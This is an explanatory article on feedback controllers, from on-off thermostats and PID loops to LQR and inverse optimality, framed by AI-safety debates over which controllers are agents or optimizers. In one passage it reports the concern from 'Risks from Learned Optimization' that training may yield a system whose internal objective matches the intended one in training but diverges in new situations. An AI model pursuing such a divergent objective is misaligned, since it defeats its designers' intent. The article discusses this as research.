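# From on-off thermostats to model predictive control and reinforcement learning: where models, search and learned objectives enter, and which controllers count as agents or optimizers

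## The control loop, an example room and three things to look for

A controller is a device or program that adjusts a process to keep a measured quantity, such as temperature or speed, close to a desired value. The most familiar example is the household thermostat, which turns a heater on when a room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. Some more elaborate controllers change their own settings while they run. Others plan the next few hours, carry out the first step and then plan again. Reinforcement learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, produces controllers by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward.

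Researchers who study the risks of AI are interested in these devices because they want to know which systems are agents (roughly, systems that act in pursuit of a goal) and which are optimizers (roughly, systems that search for the option that scores best). A thermostat is a standard simple case, and a program that plans ahead is a standard clear one. People disagree a lot about the controllers in between, and it helps to know what each of them has inside.

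### The parts of the loop

Åström and Murray (2008), in *Feedback Systems*, define control as the use of algorithms and feedback in engineered systems, and put a loop of sensing, computation and actuation at its centre. In a heated room, the sensor is a thermometer, which measures the temperature. The controller compares the reading with the setpoint, the value the user wants it to hold, say 20 °C. The difference between the two is the error. The controller uses the error to compute a signal for the actuator, the part that acts on the process, which here is the heater. The heater warms the room, the reading changes, and the cycle starts again.

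Engineers call the system being controlled the plant, a word that Recht, in *The Best Things in Life Are Model Free*, traces to chemical process engineering. Pearson's textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* counts the actuator as part of the plant, so the plant in a heated house is the house and its furnace. The rule that turns sensor signals into actuator signals is called a control law in engineering courses such as the University of Illinois' *ECE 486 Control Systems*, and a policy in reinforcement learning.

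With feedback, the heater changes the temperature and the temperature changes what the heater does. A controller without feedback runs "open loop". A boiler on a timer, for example, burns for the same hours whatever the temperature in the house. Pearson calculates the effect of feedback on a car's cruise control, using a simplified model in which one degree of throttle adds 10 mph and a 1% uphill grade takes away 5 mph. If the throttle stays at the setting that gives 65 mph on the flat, the car slows to 60 on that hill. If the controller instead multiplies the speed error by 10 and uses the result as the throttle angle, the hill slows the car by only about 0.05 mph. But an error of about 0.6 mph remains even on level ground, and raising the multiplier too far can make the loop unstable, much as a public-address system squeals when turned up too high.

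A feedback controller also acts on its sensor's reading, which may differ from what people care about. A thermostat next to a lit fireplace will leave the study cold. The same chapter has a story about a new worker at a nitroglycerin factory who was ordered to keep a reading below 300 degrees and did so by holding the thermometer under the cold tap.

### The example room

One room with fixed numbers makes the controllers easier to compare. The temperature outside is 5 °C, and the temperature inside, T, follows

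dT/dt = (5 − T + 30u) / 5

where time is in hours and u is the heater setting, from 0 (off) to 1 (full).

The equation comes from ordinary physics. MathWorks' *thermal model of a house*, for example, makes the heat loss proportional to the difference between the inside and outside temperatures, and the room warms at a rate proportional to the heater's output minus that loss. Combining the constants leaves two numbers. One is the temperature rise that full heating can sustain, which is 30 K in the example room (a difference of one kelvin is the same as a difference of one degree Celsius). The other is the time constant, 5 hours, which determines how quickly the room approaches the temperature at which it would settle. The documentation for the simulation software Vensim explains the time constant as the time in which about 63% of the gap to that temperature closes, and its own example house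 has a value of 8 hours. If the example room starts at 20 °C and the heater goes off, the 15-degree gap to the outside temperature shrinks to about 5.5 degrees in 5 hours, leaving the room near 10.5 °C.

Setting dT/dt to zero gives the long-run room temperature for each heater setting, T = 5 + 30u. The room settles at 5 °C with the heater off, 20 °C at a setting of 0.5, and 35 °C with the heater full on. If it were −10 °C outside, full heating would only just hold the room at 20 °C, and on any colder day no controller could hold it there.

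Most modern controllers act at fixed intervals, so an hourly version of the equation is useful too. If the heater setting stays constant for an hour, the gap between T and 5 + 30u shrinks by a factor of e^(−1/5), or 0.819. Multiplying that out gives

next T = 0.819 T + 0.906 + 5.44 u

If the room starts at 20 °C, it cools to 17.3 °C after an hour with the heater off, or warms to 22.7 °C after an hour of full heating.

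Unlike a real room, the example room has the same temperature everywhere and warms without delay when the heater turns on. Åström and Murray point out that real heating systems and sensors have lags, so a good thermostat "does a bit of anticipation", turning the heater off shortly before the room reaches the setpoint.

### Design time and run time

Design time is the period before the controller is switched on, and run time is the period in which it chooses actions. A model of the plant, a search or a learning process can be used in either period, so it is easy to attribute to the controller something that only its designer used.

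Suppose an engineer solves 5 + 30u = 20, gets u = 0.5, and locks the heater at that setting. The engineer used a model of the room at design time, but at run time the heater has only the setting. If the outside temperature falls to −5 °C, the room will settle at 10 °C, and no part of the device could have predicted this. Thermostats can't make such predictions either. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) grades several systems by how they represent the outcomes of their actions, and it lists "none" for the thermostat, with the model "implicit in design".

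Search can also happen only at design time. *Selection vs Control*, an essay from an online forum on AI alignment, points out that effective controllers very often come from a search process, as when engineers train a neural network to control a robot inside a physics simulation. Training tries and improves on many versions of the network, but the finished network may be a fixed rule that doesn't compare alternatives.

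Whether a device counts as an agent can depend on whether we include its design or training. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) calls thermostats and reinforcement learning agents "border-line cases". It defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. If someone altered a heater so that it cooled the room, an existing thermostat would carry on as before, so on its own it is not an agent. But its designers would probably have built a different thermostat if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count. Similarly, a trained policy is usually frozen after training, so it counts only together with its training process. Kenton and colleagues think the creation process should often be included, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from it.

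### The series of controllers

From simple to elaborate, the main kinds are:

1. On-off (or "bang-bang") control, as in an ordinary thermostat, runs the actuator either fully on or fully off.
2. A PID loop sets the actuator according to the present error, its accumulated sum and its rate of change.
3. Some controllers run a fixed formula that engineers derived at design time from a model of the plant and a cost function, which is a formula that scores outcomes, lower being better.
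4. Adaptive controllers change their own parameters at run time in response to data.
5. Model predictive control uses a model at run time to compare plans several steps long, carries out the first step of the best plan, and then plans again.
6. Reinforcement learning trains a policy, or an estimate of future reward, by trial and error, and engineers sometimes combine the result with a model and a planner.

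### Three tests

Three features help tell these controllers apart: an explicit model, a search over action sequences, and a learned objective. Each has a test that applies to the device as it runs, so a model that exists only on the engineer's laptop doesn't count.

An explicit model is a part of the controller that one can read out and use to predict what the plant will do. In the example room, it would take a temperature and a heater setting and return a later temperature. A controller that stores the hourly equation has such a model, since the equation returns 17.3 °C when given 20 °C and "off". The thermostat that shuts off a little early is a harder case, because it behaves as if it had predicted the extra warming. But if the early shut-off is only a fixed adjustment, one can't read a temperature forecast out of it. One could infer from the adjustment what kind of room its maker had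 in mind, but that would be a conclusion about the maker rather than a model in the thermostat.

Search over action sequences means comparing several possible futures by their predicted scores before acting. A controller might consider off, half and full heating for each of the next four hours, which makes 81 possible sequences. It predicts the temperatures each sequence would lead to, adds up the squared distances from 20 °C, and starts on the sequence with the lowest total. A controller that puts the current reading into a formula and gets one output is not searching, even if the output is the same one the search would have picked. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer by the search algorithm inside it, so input-output behaviour cannot settle whether a system is one. Practical planning software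 rarely lists every sequence. It usually starts from one candidate and improves it step by step, but this still counts as search because it scores several candidates before the heater gets a command.

A learned objective is a score that is used to select actions and that came from training rather than from a designer. Checking for one means finding the score and tracing where it came from. The squared distance from 20 °C doesn't qualify, because an engineer wrote it. Learned behaviour doesn't imply a learned objective. In reinforcement learning, the designer usually writes the reward, and training changes the policy until it earns a lot of reward, but the resulting policy may be a rule that contains no score. Hubinger and colleagues worry about the case where training does produce a system with an objective inside. Nobody specified that objective, so it might agree with the intended one in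 training and then differ from it in new situations.

Some controllers meet a criterion only partly. Pearson mentions thermostats that learn what the temperature should be from when people are at home. Such a thermostat learns its setpoint from data, but a designer still wrote the rule that the heater should respond to the distance from the setpoint, so its objective is learned only in a fairly limited sense.

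The three features don't appear one at a time or in a fixed order as controllers get more elaborate. The thermostat that learns its setpoint has a partly learned target but needs no model of the room and no search. According to *Selection vs Control*, a guided missile can track its target with a simple world model and steer by explicit formulae, without search, though the essay's account of actual missiles is tentative. A route planner on a phone has a model (the map) and compares candidate routes, but it has no actuator and controls nothing. A PID loop has no model of the plant, no search and no learned objective. Even so, Recht shows that its accumulated-error term is mathematically identical to gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, when the plant's output is the slope of some function and the aim is to bring that slope to zero.

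### Why the thermostat keeps coming up

People who define agency often use the thermostat as an example, and most of them don't count it as an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) classes it as a "delegated system" rather than an agent, on the grounds that it only compares the temperature with a setpoint and cannot appraise what is significant. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) takes the thermostat as evidence that behaviour alone can't show whether a system is an agent, because a thermostat "merely reacts". Miehling and colleagues object that it cannot adapt when the effects of its actions change. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (2025) notes that some approaches in AI call thermostats agents, but reserves the word for systems that deliberate with a model.

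These authors mostly agree about the thermostat, but for different reasons, which lead to different answers for more elaborate controllers. If a thermostat falls short because it has no model, then a controller that uses a model in a fixed formula has what the thermostat lacks. If it falls short because it can't adapt, an adaptive controller does better, even one that never compares two plans. A planner with a fixed model searches but doesn't adapt, because its model stays the same when the heater wears out.

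Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, doubt that there is a single right answer to whether even a thermostat is an agent. They argue that the verdict depends on choices the observer makes first, such as where to draw the system's boundary and what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° fits the description of a device with the goal of setting it to 20°. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal proof to later work. *Selection vs Control* is less sceptical and compares bottle caps, thermostats, living plants, guided missiles and chess programs. Only the chess program clearly searches, but the author thinks things become "agent-like" somewhere before that point. *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a question on the same forum network, asks for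 an accepted threshold. The reply was that pinning it down exactly is "kind of an open research question".

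## On-off thermostats and PID loops

### Thresholds, dead band and limit cycle

The simplest thermostat would turn the heater on below a single threshold, such as 20 °C, and off above it. Near 20 °C, a small draught or sensor noise would then switch the heater on and off many times a minute. Real thermostats therefore have two thresholds, such as 19.5 and 20.5 °C. The heater turns on when the temperature falls to 19.5 °C and stays on until it reaches 20.5 °C. In the dead band between the two thresholds, the thermostat leaves the heater as it is.

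At 20 °C the heater may therefore be on or off, depending on which threshold the room temperature reached last. Engineers call this dependence on history hysteresis. It gives the thermostat one bit of memory. In many older thermostats, a magnet provided the hysteresis. A coil of two bonded metals bent as the temperature changed and moved an electrical contact, and the magnet held the contact closed until the coil had bent far enough to pull it away.

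With the heater on, the example room heads towards 35 °C, and the gap to 35 shrinks from 15.5 to 14.5 degrees as the room warms through the band. By the room's equation, that takes 5 × ln(15.5/14.5) hours, or 20 minutes. With the heater off, the room heads towards 5 °C and the gap to 5 shrinks by the same amounts, from 15.5 to 14.5 degrees, so cooling also takes 20 minutes. A full cycle takes 40 minutes, so the heater starts 36 times a day.

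The room ends up in this cycle wherever it starts. From 10 °C, the heater runs for about 2 hours 40 minutes before the 40-minute cycle begins. From 25 °C, the room first cools for a little over an hour and a half. A repeating oscillation that nearby starting points lead into is called a limit cycle. The width of the oscillation comes mostly from the dead band, but narrowing the band makes the heater start more often. With thresholds at 19.9 and 20.1 °C, the heater would run for 4 minutes at a time and start 180 times a day.

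If it is −4 °C outside, full heating can warm the room to at most 26 °C, so the room takes 50 minutes to warm through the band and about 12.5 minutes to cool back through it. The heater is now on for 80% of the time instead of 50%. This is the right amount of heat for the weather, but the thermostat didn't calculate it and has no outdoor sensor. The heater runs longer because the room warms more slowly.

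### The anticipator

Real furnaces keep giving off heat for a while after they shut down. If the heater in the example room kept delivering full heat for six minutes after switching off at 20.5 °C, the room would warm to about 20.8 °C. Many thermostats reduce this overshoot with an anticipator, a small electric heater beside the temperature sensor. Current flows through it only while the furnace is running, so the sensor gets slightly warmer than the room and the thermostat switches the furnace off early.

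If the anticipator warms the sensor by 0.3 degrees, the thermostat shuts off the furnace when the room is actually at 20.2 °C, and the leftover heat brings it up to 20.5 °C. The device doesn't compute a future temperature, though, as a change in the weather shows. At −4 °C outside, the same six minutes of leftover heat raise the room by only about 0.1 degrees. The anticipator still stops the furnace 0.3 degrees early, so the room peaks at 20.3 °C, whereas a device that predicted the temperature would have run the furnace a little longer.

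### The proportional term

Ziegler and Nichols (1942), in *Optimum Settings for Automatic Controllers*, treat on-off control as the extreme case of proportional control, in which the correction grows with the error. The gain, which they call "sensitivity", is the size of the correction per unit of error. An on-off controller has infinite gain because even the smallest error produces the largest correction. They point out that such control always oscillates, though sometimes too little to matter. Industry generally preferred a gain low enough for the oscillations to die out.

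Let e be the error, 20 − T, and suppose the heater setting is u = 0.5e, a gain of 0.5 per kelvin. The heater is full on at 18 °C or below, off at 20 °C or above, and somewhere in between otherwise. Suppose also that the controller updates the heater every few seconds. This room can't stay at 20 °C, because at 20 °C the error is zero and the heater is off. It settles where the heat that the error calls for equals the heat the room loses:

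T = 5 + 30 × 0.5 × (20 − T)

which gives T = 19.06 °C with the heater at 0.47. The remaining 0.94 degrees is the offset. At −4 °C outside the room settles at 18.5 °C.

A higher gain makes the offset smaller. With a gain of 5, the room settles at 19.9 °C. But the textbook chapter *PID Control* gives two reasons not to raise the gain indefinitely. First, a high gain makes the room temperature follow sensor errors more closely. Even at a gain of 0.5, a thermometer that reads one degree too high leaves the room 0.94 degrees colder than an accurate one would. Second, when the plant responds with a lag, a high gain usually makes the loop unstable, because the controller is always correcting an error that has already changed.

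Another remedy is to add a constant, called a bias, to the heater setting. With u = 0.5 + 0.5e, the heater runs at half power when the error is zero, which is enough to hold the room at the setpoint when it is 5 °C outside. But at −4 °C the room settles at 19.44 °C, so someone would have to adjust the bias every time the outside temperature changed.

### The integral term

The integral term makes that adjustment automatically. It adds up the error over time, so that even a small error, if it lasts, eventually produces a large correction. With all three terms, the textbook formula is

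u = gain × (e + (1/Ti) ∫e dt + Td de/dt)

where the integral time Ti and the derivative time Td set the strength of the second and third terms. Without the derivative term this is a PI controller. Early makers called integral action "automatic reset", and Ziegler and Nichols measured it by how often it repeats the proportional correction. With an integral time of one hour and a steady error, the integral term adds an amount equal to the proportional term every hour.

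The integral term removes the offset. If the room settled with a constant nonzero error, the integral would keep growing or shrinking and the heater setting would keep changing, so the room wouldn't stay settled. If the room does settle, and the heater isn't at one of its limits, the error must be zero.

In the example room, with the gain still at 0.5 and an integral time of one hour, the temperature settles at 20 °C, with the integral term at 0.5 and the proportional term at zero. If the outside temperature suddenly drops to −4 °C, the room dips to about 19.6 °C after 35 minutes and is back within about 0.1 °C of 20 °C after two hours. In the meantime the integral term climbs from 0.5 to 0.8, the setting that holds 20 °C in the new weather.

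### The derivative term

The derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. Suppose the room is at 19 °C, 1 degree below the setpoint, and warming at 2 degrees an hour. If the derivative time is 15 minutes, the controller acts as if the error were 0.5 degrees. So the heater eases off before the room reaches the setpoint, which damps the overshoot. The chapter describes this as control based on a predicted error, found by extending the error curve in a straight line for the length of the derivative time.

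The derivative term's extra damping helps when there is a lag between the heater and the thermometer. If the derivative time is too long, the damping weakens again. The term also amplifies fast sensor noise, so practical controllers filter it. Ziegler and Nichols, who knew it under the trade name "Pre-Act", reported remarkable improvements on some processes and found it worse than useless on others. Engineers often leave it switched off. A process with first-order dynamics, such as the example room, doesn't need it, because a PI controller can achieve any desired performance as long as the actuator stays within its limits.

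### Windup

Those limits cause a problem that engineers call windup. If it is −13 °C outside, full heating can hold the example room at only 17 °C, so the error stays at 3 degrees and the integral keeps growing. After ten hours, the integral has added 0.5 × 3 × 10 = 15 to the heater setting, which can't go above 1.

Now suppose the outside temperature jumps to 5 °C. The room warms past 20 °C in less than an hour, but the integral term is still so large that the heater stays at full power. The integral term has to "unwind" through error in the opposite direction, which takes about five hours in all. By then the room is at nearly 29 °C.

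The usual cure is to stop adding up the error whenever the actuator is at its limit and the sum would push it further. Another is to reduce the integral using the difference between the controller's output and the actuator's actual setting. According to *PID Control*, makers of early controllers knew about windup and had several tricks against it, often kept as trade secrets. Engineers rediscovered the problem when they moved to digital controllers.

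### Tuning

An engineer has to choose a PID controller's gain, integral time and derivative time. *Development of the PID controller* (Bennett, 1993) traces Ziegler and Nichols's method for choosing them to extensive investigations at the Taylor Instrument Companies, where both men worked. The method needs no equation for the plant. The engineer turns off the integral and derivative terms and raises the gain until a small oscillation neither grows nor dies away. The engineer then notes this gain, called the "ultimate sensitivity", and the period of the oscillation.

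For proportional control alone, Ziegler and Nichols recommend half of the ultimate gain. Each wave is then about a quarter of the size of the one before, which they considered a good compromise between oscillation and offset. For a PI controller, they recommend 0.45 times the ultimate gain and an integral time equal to the ultimate period divided by 1.2. For a PID controller, the gain is 0.6 times the ultimate gain, and a table from the University of Utah gives the integral time as half the ultimate period and the derivative time as an eighth of it. According to the same notes, these rules usually produce quite a bit of overshoot, so the engineer will probably want to adjust the results.

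The example room has no lag, so under continuous proportional control it never oscillates and has no ultimate gain. If the controller acts only once an hour, the ultimate gain is 0.33. Above that, the heater overcorrects every time, and at a gain of 0.5 the temperature would swing between roughly 18 and 21 °C. At the ultimate gain the oscillation has a period of two hours, so the rules for PI control give a gain of 0.15 and an integral time of 1 hour 40 minutes. If the integral adds up the errors from earlier hours, a sudden drop to −4 °C outside cools the room to about 18.4 °C, and the temperature then overshoots to 20.4 °C before settling.

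Engineers still tune many loops by judgment. *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* (2026) describes the ordinary procedure as changing the setpoint, looking at the response and adjusting a gain. Some controllers tune themselves with a relay oscillation test. Settings don't always carry over between controllers, because manufacturers implement the PID formula in different forms. Bauer (2026) adds that the PID blocks in process control systems come with very little documentation and that users can't edit their code.

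### How common PID is

The most often quoted figure for how widely PID is used comes from a survey by the automation company Honeywell, reported in 2000. Desborough and Miller's *Increasing Customer Value of Industrial Control Performance Monitoring* says the survey sampled 11,600 regulatory controllers at 18 facilities in the refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper industries. About 97% of them used PID feedback. This is strong evidence about those industries at that time, but it doesn't cover cars or household devices. *Model-Free PID Tuning by Step-Response Inspection* (2026) still relies on the figure. A 1989 Japanese study, cited in *PID Tuning via Desired Step Response Curve Fitting* (2025), also found PID in more than 90% of loops.

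More recent evidence is mostly opinion. In a survey described by IFAC (2019), the International Federation of Automatic Control, members of its industry committee rated PID highest for impact among various control technologies. Slides that IFAC (2018) prepared for its council report that 91% of respondents rated PID's current impact as high, and 78% expected its future impact to be high. Åström and Hägglund (2019) offer an "educated guess" that engineers install billions of PID loops a year, in applications ranging from phones to traction control.

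Desborough and Miller say PID dominates because it works very well in most applications, is easy to understand and comes pre-programmed in every control system. They also estimated that a dynamic model with one input and one output cost $250 to $1,000 in engineering time alone, and that models existed for far less than 1% of the processes under regulatory control. Most of these loops therefore had no model to put into the controller.

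PID controllers are common, but many perform poorly. In a separate sample of 26,000, only about a third performed acceptably or better. Another 36% were effectively not controlling anything, because an operator had switched them to manual or their output was stuck at a limit much of the time.

### PID and gradient descent

Recht calls PID the "gradient descent" of control, partly because both methods are simple and used nearly everywhere, and partly because the integral term can be identical to gradient descent. Integral control repeatedly changes the actuator setting in proportion to the error, just as gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step downhill in proportion to the slope.

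The example room fits this description if the controller waits long enough between changes for the temperature to settle, say a day. The settled error, 20 − T, is the negative slope of 15(u − 0.5)², which has its minimum at u = 0.5. Suppose the heater setting u starts at zero and each day the controller adds 0.02 times the error. The setting goes from 0 to 0.3, 0.42 and 0.468, and the settled temperature from 5 °C to 14, 17.6 and 19.0 °C. At −4 °C outside, the same rule descends 15(u − 0.8)² instead.

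Recht extends the comparison to the other terms. A PI controller combines a gradient step with a "proximal" step, which uses the slope at the new point instead of the old one. With suitable settings, the full PID formula becomes gradient descent with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one, or a refinement of it called Nesterov's method. But these settings include a negative proportional gain, which on its own would turn a heater down when the room got colder. The derivative term only cancels this effect when an error first appears, so the match is more useful for mathematical analysis than for heating control. It also assumes a plant whose output depends only on the present input, while a real room takes hours to respond. Recht sees a parallel in tuning as well. People who train neural networks often look for the largest step size that doesn't make training diverge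 and work back from there, much as Ziegler and Nichols worked back from the ultimate gain.

This doesn't by itself make an integral controller an optimizer, because the controller doesn't contain the function 15(u − 0.5)² and can't evaluate it at a setting it hasn't tried. It only receives the error that the room produces at the present setting. A program that trains a neural network, by contrast, has the function it is minimizing and can compute its value and slope without changing anything outside the computer.

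### An explicit target, but no model, search or learning

On-off thermostats and PID controllers have an explicit target, the setpoint. It is a stored number or the position of a dial, which one can find and change to alter the controller's behaviour. It is about the simplest target a controller can have. It specifies a temperature but doesn't rank outcomes, so it doesn't determine whether one degree too cold for two hours is worse than two degrees too cold for one hour, or how much fuel it is worth burning to avoid either. A cost function would have to settle these questions.

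The setpoint also comes from outside the loop. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) gives 20 °C as the conventional winter value for heated buildings. It also describes a formula that sets the target to 0.31 times the average outdoor temperature plus 17.8, or 20.9 °C when the average is 10 °C. That target changes through the year, but a person still wrote the rule that changes it. Neither setpoint is a learned objective. Choosing the gains from test data doesn't produce one either, since the data affect how strongly the controller reacts, not what it aims for. The quarter-size waves that Ziegler and Nichols recommended were a goal for the person doing the tuning.

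The derivative term comes closest to an explicit model. In the earlier example, with the room at 19 °C and warming by 2 degrees an hour, the controller can be read as forecasting 19.5 °C in 15 minutes. But this forecast doesn't depend on what the heater does next. After 15 minutes the room would be at about 18.3 °C if the heater shut off at that moment, and at 19.8 °C with full heating. An explicit model has to give a different forecast for each case.

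These controllers don't search either. A PID controller computes a single heater setting, and a thermostat only compares one reading with its thresholds. On-off switching is optimal for some problems, such as warming a room in the shortest time, but a thermostat doesn't choose it by solving an optimization problem.

The integral's memory is harder to judge, because it does seem to hold some information about the room. At −4 °C outside it settles at 0.8, and someone who knew the room's equation and the heater's condition could work out the outdoor temperature from that number. The controller can't. The integral would also settle at 0.8 if it were still 5 °C outside but the heater had lost 37.5% of its power. It stores the setting that has recently worked, whatever the reason, and doesn't predict what would happen at another setting, although control theorists do say that, in one sense, an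 integral term models a constant disturbance.

Lund University's slides on PID describe a speaker at a 1989 conference on model predictive control who compared using a PI controller to driving with only the rear-view mirror, and who expected model predictive control to replace it soon. In the plants that Desborough and Miller surveyed, model predictive controllers instead typically adjusted the setpoints of existing PID loops. The comparison is fair in that a PI controller's memory is a record of past errors. That memory can be physically very simple. *PID Control* notes that in some early controllers a motor drove the valve directly and did the integrating, so the accumulated error was just the position of the valve.

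## Controllers designed from a model and a cost that run a fixed formula

An engineer who has a model of the plant and a cost function can work out the best way to run the plant before building the controller. Sometimes the answer is a short formula, and the controller only needs to store that formula.

Yokoyama (1969), in *The Inverse Problem of the Optimal Regulator*, introduces the subject with the example of a heated room. Bringing the room from 10 °C to a steady 20 °C as fast as possible is an open-loop problem, whose solution is a plan for one starting temperature. In this example, the heater runs at full power for 2 hours 33 minutes and at half power after that. But people open doors and the weather changes, so the controller has to bring the room back from many different temperatures. Yokoyama considers it unreasonable to calculate a plan for each when a single feedback law can cover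 them all.

### Moving a cart in the shortest time

Unlike the room, a cart has momentum. Suppose a motor can accelerate the cart at up to 1 m/s² in either direction and has to move it 1 m along a track, from rest to rest, in the shortest time. The fastest plan is full thrust for 1 second, which brings the cart to 0.5 m at 1 m/s, then full braking for 1 second, which stops it at 1 m.

No plan is faster. If the trip takes D seconds, the speed after t seconds is at most t, because the cart started from rest, and at most D − t, because it has to stop by the end. The cart therefore covers the most distance in D seconds if its speed rises steadily to D/2 at half-time and then falls steadily to zero. That distance is the area of the triangle under the speed graph, D²/4, so covering 1 m takes at least 2 seconds.

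The best plan also has at most two parts from other starting points, each with the motor at full power. Yokoyama describes finding a feedback law this way, by calculating the best plans from various starting points and looking for what they have in common. For the cart, the common rule depends on the stopping distance, which is v²/2 metres at a speed of v. If the cart is moving towards the target and the remaining distance is no more than v²/2, it brakes. Otherwise it pushes towards the target at full thrust.

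Suppose something bumps the cart at the halfway point and slows it to 0.6 m/s. A timer running the original plan would apply full reverse thrust for the next second and leave the cart at 0.6 m, rolling backwards at 0.4 m/s. At 0.6 m/s the cart needs 0.18 m to stop and has 0.5 m left, so the feedback rule accelerates it for another 0.22 seconds before braking. It stops at the target 0.05 seconds later than planned.

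This is on-off control, as in a thermostat, but here it is the solution of an optimization problem. The finished device only compares the remaining distance with v²/2 and does not solve that problem itself.

That stopping distance is a forecast, and it is the closest thing the device has to an explicit model. But it predicts only how far the cart will travel under full braking, not what any other thrust would do. It also has the acceleration of 1 m/s² built in. If a heavy load cut the acceleration to 0.8 m/s², the cart would brake too late and overshoot by 11 cm, and the device could not determine the cause.

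### The linear quadratic regulator

Shortest-time control ignores fuel and wear. The linear quadratic regulator, which applies to plants described by a linear equation, balances errors against control effort by minimizing a cost function that sums the squares of both over time.

For the example room, let x be the temperature minus 20 °C and let w be the heater setting minus 0.5, the setting that holds 20 °C when it is 5 °C outside. The room's equation becomes

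dx/dt = −0.2x + 6w

and the cost is the total of x² + r w² over all future time. The designer chooses the weight r. With r = 100, for example, running the heater 0.1 away from its balancing setting is as bad as an error of 1 degree.

The solution starts from the total future cost of a given error, assuming that the controller acts in the best way from now on. This is a value function. In this problem it has the form Px², where P is a number still to be found. Over a short time dt, the controller pays (x² + r w²) dt, and the future cost changes by 2Px(−0.2x + 6w) dt. The best w makes the sum of these two as small as possible. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives

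w = −(6P/r) x

which is proportional control with a gain of 6P/r. With the best control, the future cost must fall by exactly as much as the controller pays, so the sum is zero. Substituting the formula for w gives

1 − 0.4P − 36P²/r = 0

This is the Riccati equation for the room. With r = 100, its positive solution is P = 1.20 and the gain is 0.072. A smaller weight on the heater gives a more forceful controller:

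| Weight r | Gain | Time for 63% of an error to disappear | Error at which the heater reaches a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.97 | 10 minutes | 0.5 K |
| 3.53 | 0.50 | 19 minutes | 1.0 K |
| 100 | 0.072 | 95 minutes | 6.9 K |

The method became standard after Rudolf Kalman published it in 1960. *Kalman on dynamics and control* (Bernhard and Deschamps, 2017) describes how quickly the Apollo lunar programme took up his work. In the general case, P and the plant's coefficients are matrices, so the same equation can handle a building with many rooms and heaters. Kalman also gave conditions that guarantee the controller is stable. Broadly, the inputs must be able to steer every part of the plant, and it must be possible to infer what every part is doing from the outputs. If the task has a fixed end time, the gain varies with time. The designer calculates it by working backwards from the end,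 and the controller follows the stored schedule.

Bernhard and Deschamps point out that the designer computes the gain "off line", before the controller runs. For the room with r = 100, the controller just computes u = 0.5 + 0.072 × (20 − T). The designer used a model, a cost and an optimization, but the device stores only the formula's three numbers and has no explicit model or search.

The derivation ignores the heater's limits, so the formula holds only for errors smaller than those in the last column of the table. It also assumes that the heater setting can change continuously. If the controller instead acts once an hour, and the cost adds up hourly values with r = 3.53, the corresponding equation gives a gain of about 0.14 rather than 0.5. Many problems have no such formula. Yokoyama wrote in 1969 that complete answers existed only for a few classes of problems with relatively simple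 equations.

Designers also don't always care about the cost they write down. Economists have applied the method to national economies, including a 20-variable model of Italy's. According to Bernhard and Deschamps, the emphasis in this kind of work is much more on finding policies that behave well than on minimizing any specific cost. The weights then serve more as settings to adjust until the policy behaves well than as a statement of what the designer wants.

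### Reading a cost back from a controller

Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, studied the inverse problem of finding every cost function for which a given control law is optimal. He assumed a linear plant, a linear control law with a single output, and quadratic costs. Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, had already solved some simple cases of a similar problem.

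Proportional control of the room with a gain of 0.5 makes a good test, because no optimization produced that gain. Yokoyama restates Kalman's conditions as two equations. If the weight on w² is 1, the first is 6P = 0.5, so P = 1/12. The second gives the weight on x² as 2P × 3.2 − 0.5², where 3.2 per hour is the rate at which errors shrink under this controller (0.2 from heat loss and 3 from the heater). The result is 0.283. Dividing the whole cost by 0.283 doesn't change which controller is best, and it gives

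x² + 3.53w²

This is the same cost that gives a gain of 0.5 in the table. Proportional control with that gain is exactly optimal for this cost, as long as the error is at most 1 degree and the heater stays within its limits. For an initial error of 1 degree, the total cost is 0.294 with a gain of 0.5, compared with 0.359 with a gain of 0.25 and 0.365 with a gain of 1.

The same steps show that any positive gain k, not just 0.5, is optimal when the weight on w² is 1/(k² + k/15). Even if a technician picked a positive gain at random, an analyst could find a cost that makes it optimal.

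Kalman's condition excludes some controllers. A gain of −0.02 would turn the heater up slightly as the room got warmer. The room would still settle at 20 °C, because its heat loss rises faster with temperature than the heater's output does. But the equations would give a negative weight on x², so the controller would be optimal only for a cost that rewarded being away from 20 °C.

More flexible costs remove even this restriction. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear control law without memory is optimal for some quadratic cost, if the cost can include a term that multiplies the state by the control. For example, the cost (w + kx)² measures how far the heater is from the setting that a controller with gain k would choose. That controller always has zero cost, but only because the cost restates its behaviour. For controllers that act at fixed intervals, *Constrained Controller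 and Observer Design by Inverse Optimality* (2020) proves the less trivial result that any linear feedback that stabilizes the plant is optimal for some cost that is positive whenever the state or the control is away from zero.

Usually more than one cost fits the same controller. Yokoyama gives an example from earlier work by Suga that amounts to a cart with no limit on its thrust. If y is the cart's position relative to the target and v its speed, a thrust of −(y + 1.73v) minimizes the total of y² + v² + thrust². Adding any multiple of y × v to the cost doesn't change this, because the sum of y × v over a trip that ends at the target depends only on where the cart started. Yokoyama found some of Suga's costs unrealistic because they can be negative, but the ambiguity remains even among positive ones.

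The cost attributed to a controller can also change while its gain stays the same. Suppose someone installs a heater twice as powerful in the example room and resets the balancing setting to 0.25. With the gain still at 0.5, the controller is now optimal for x² + 3.75w². An engineer who still wanted to minimize x² + 3.53w² would have to raise the gain to 0.516.

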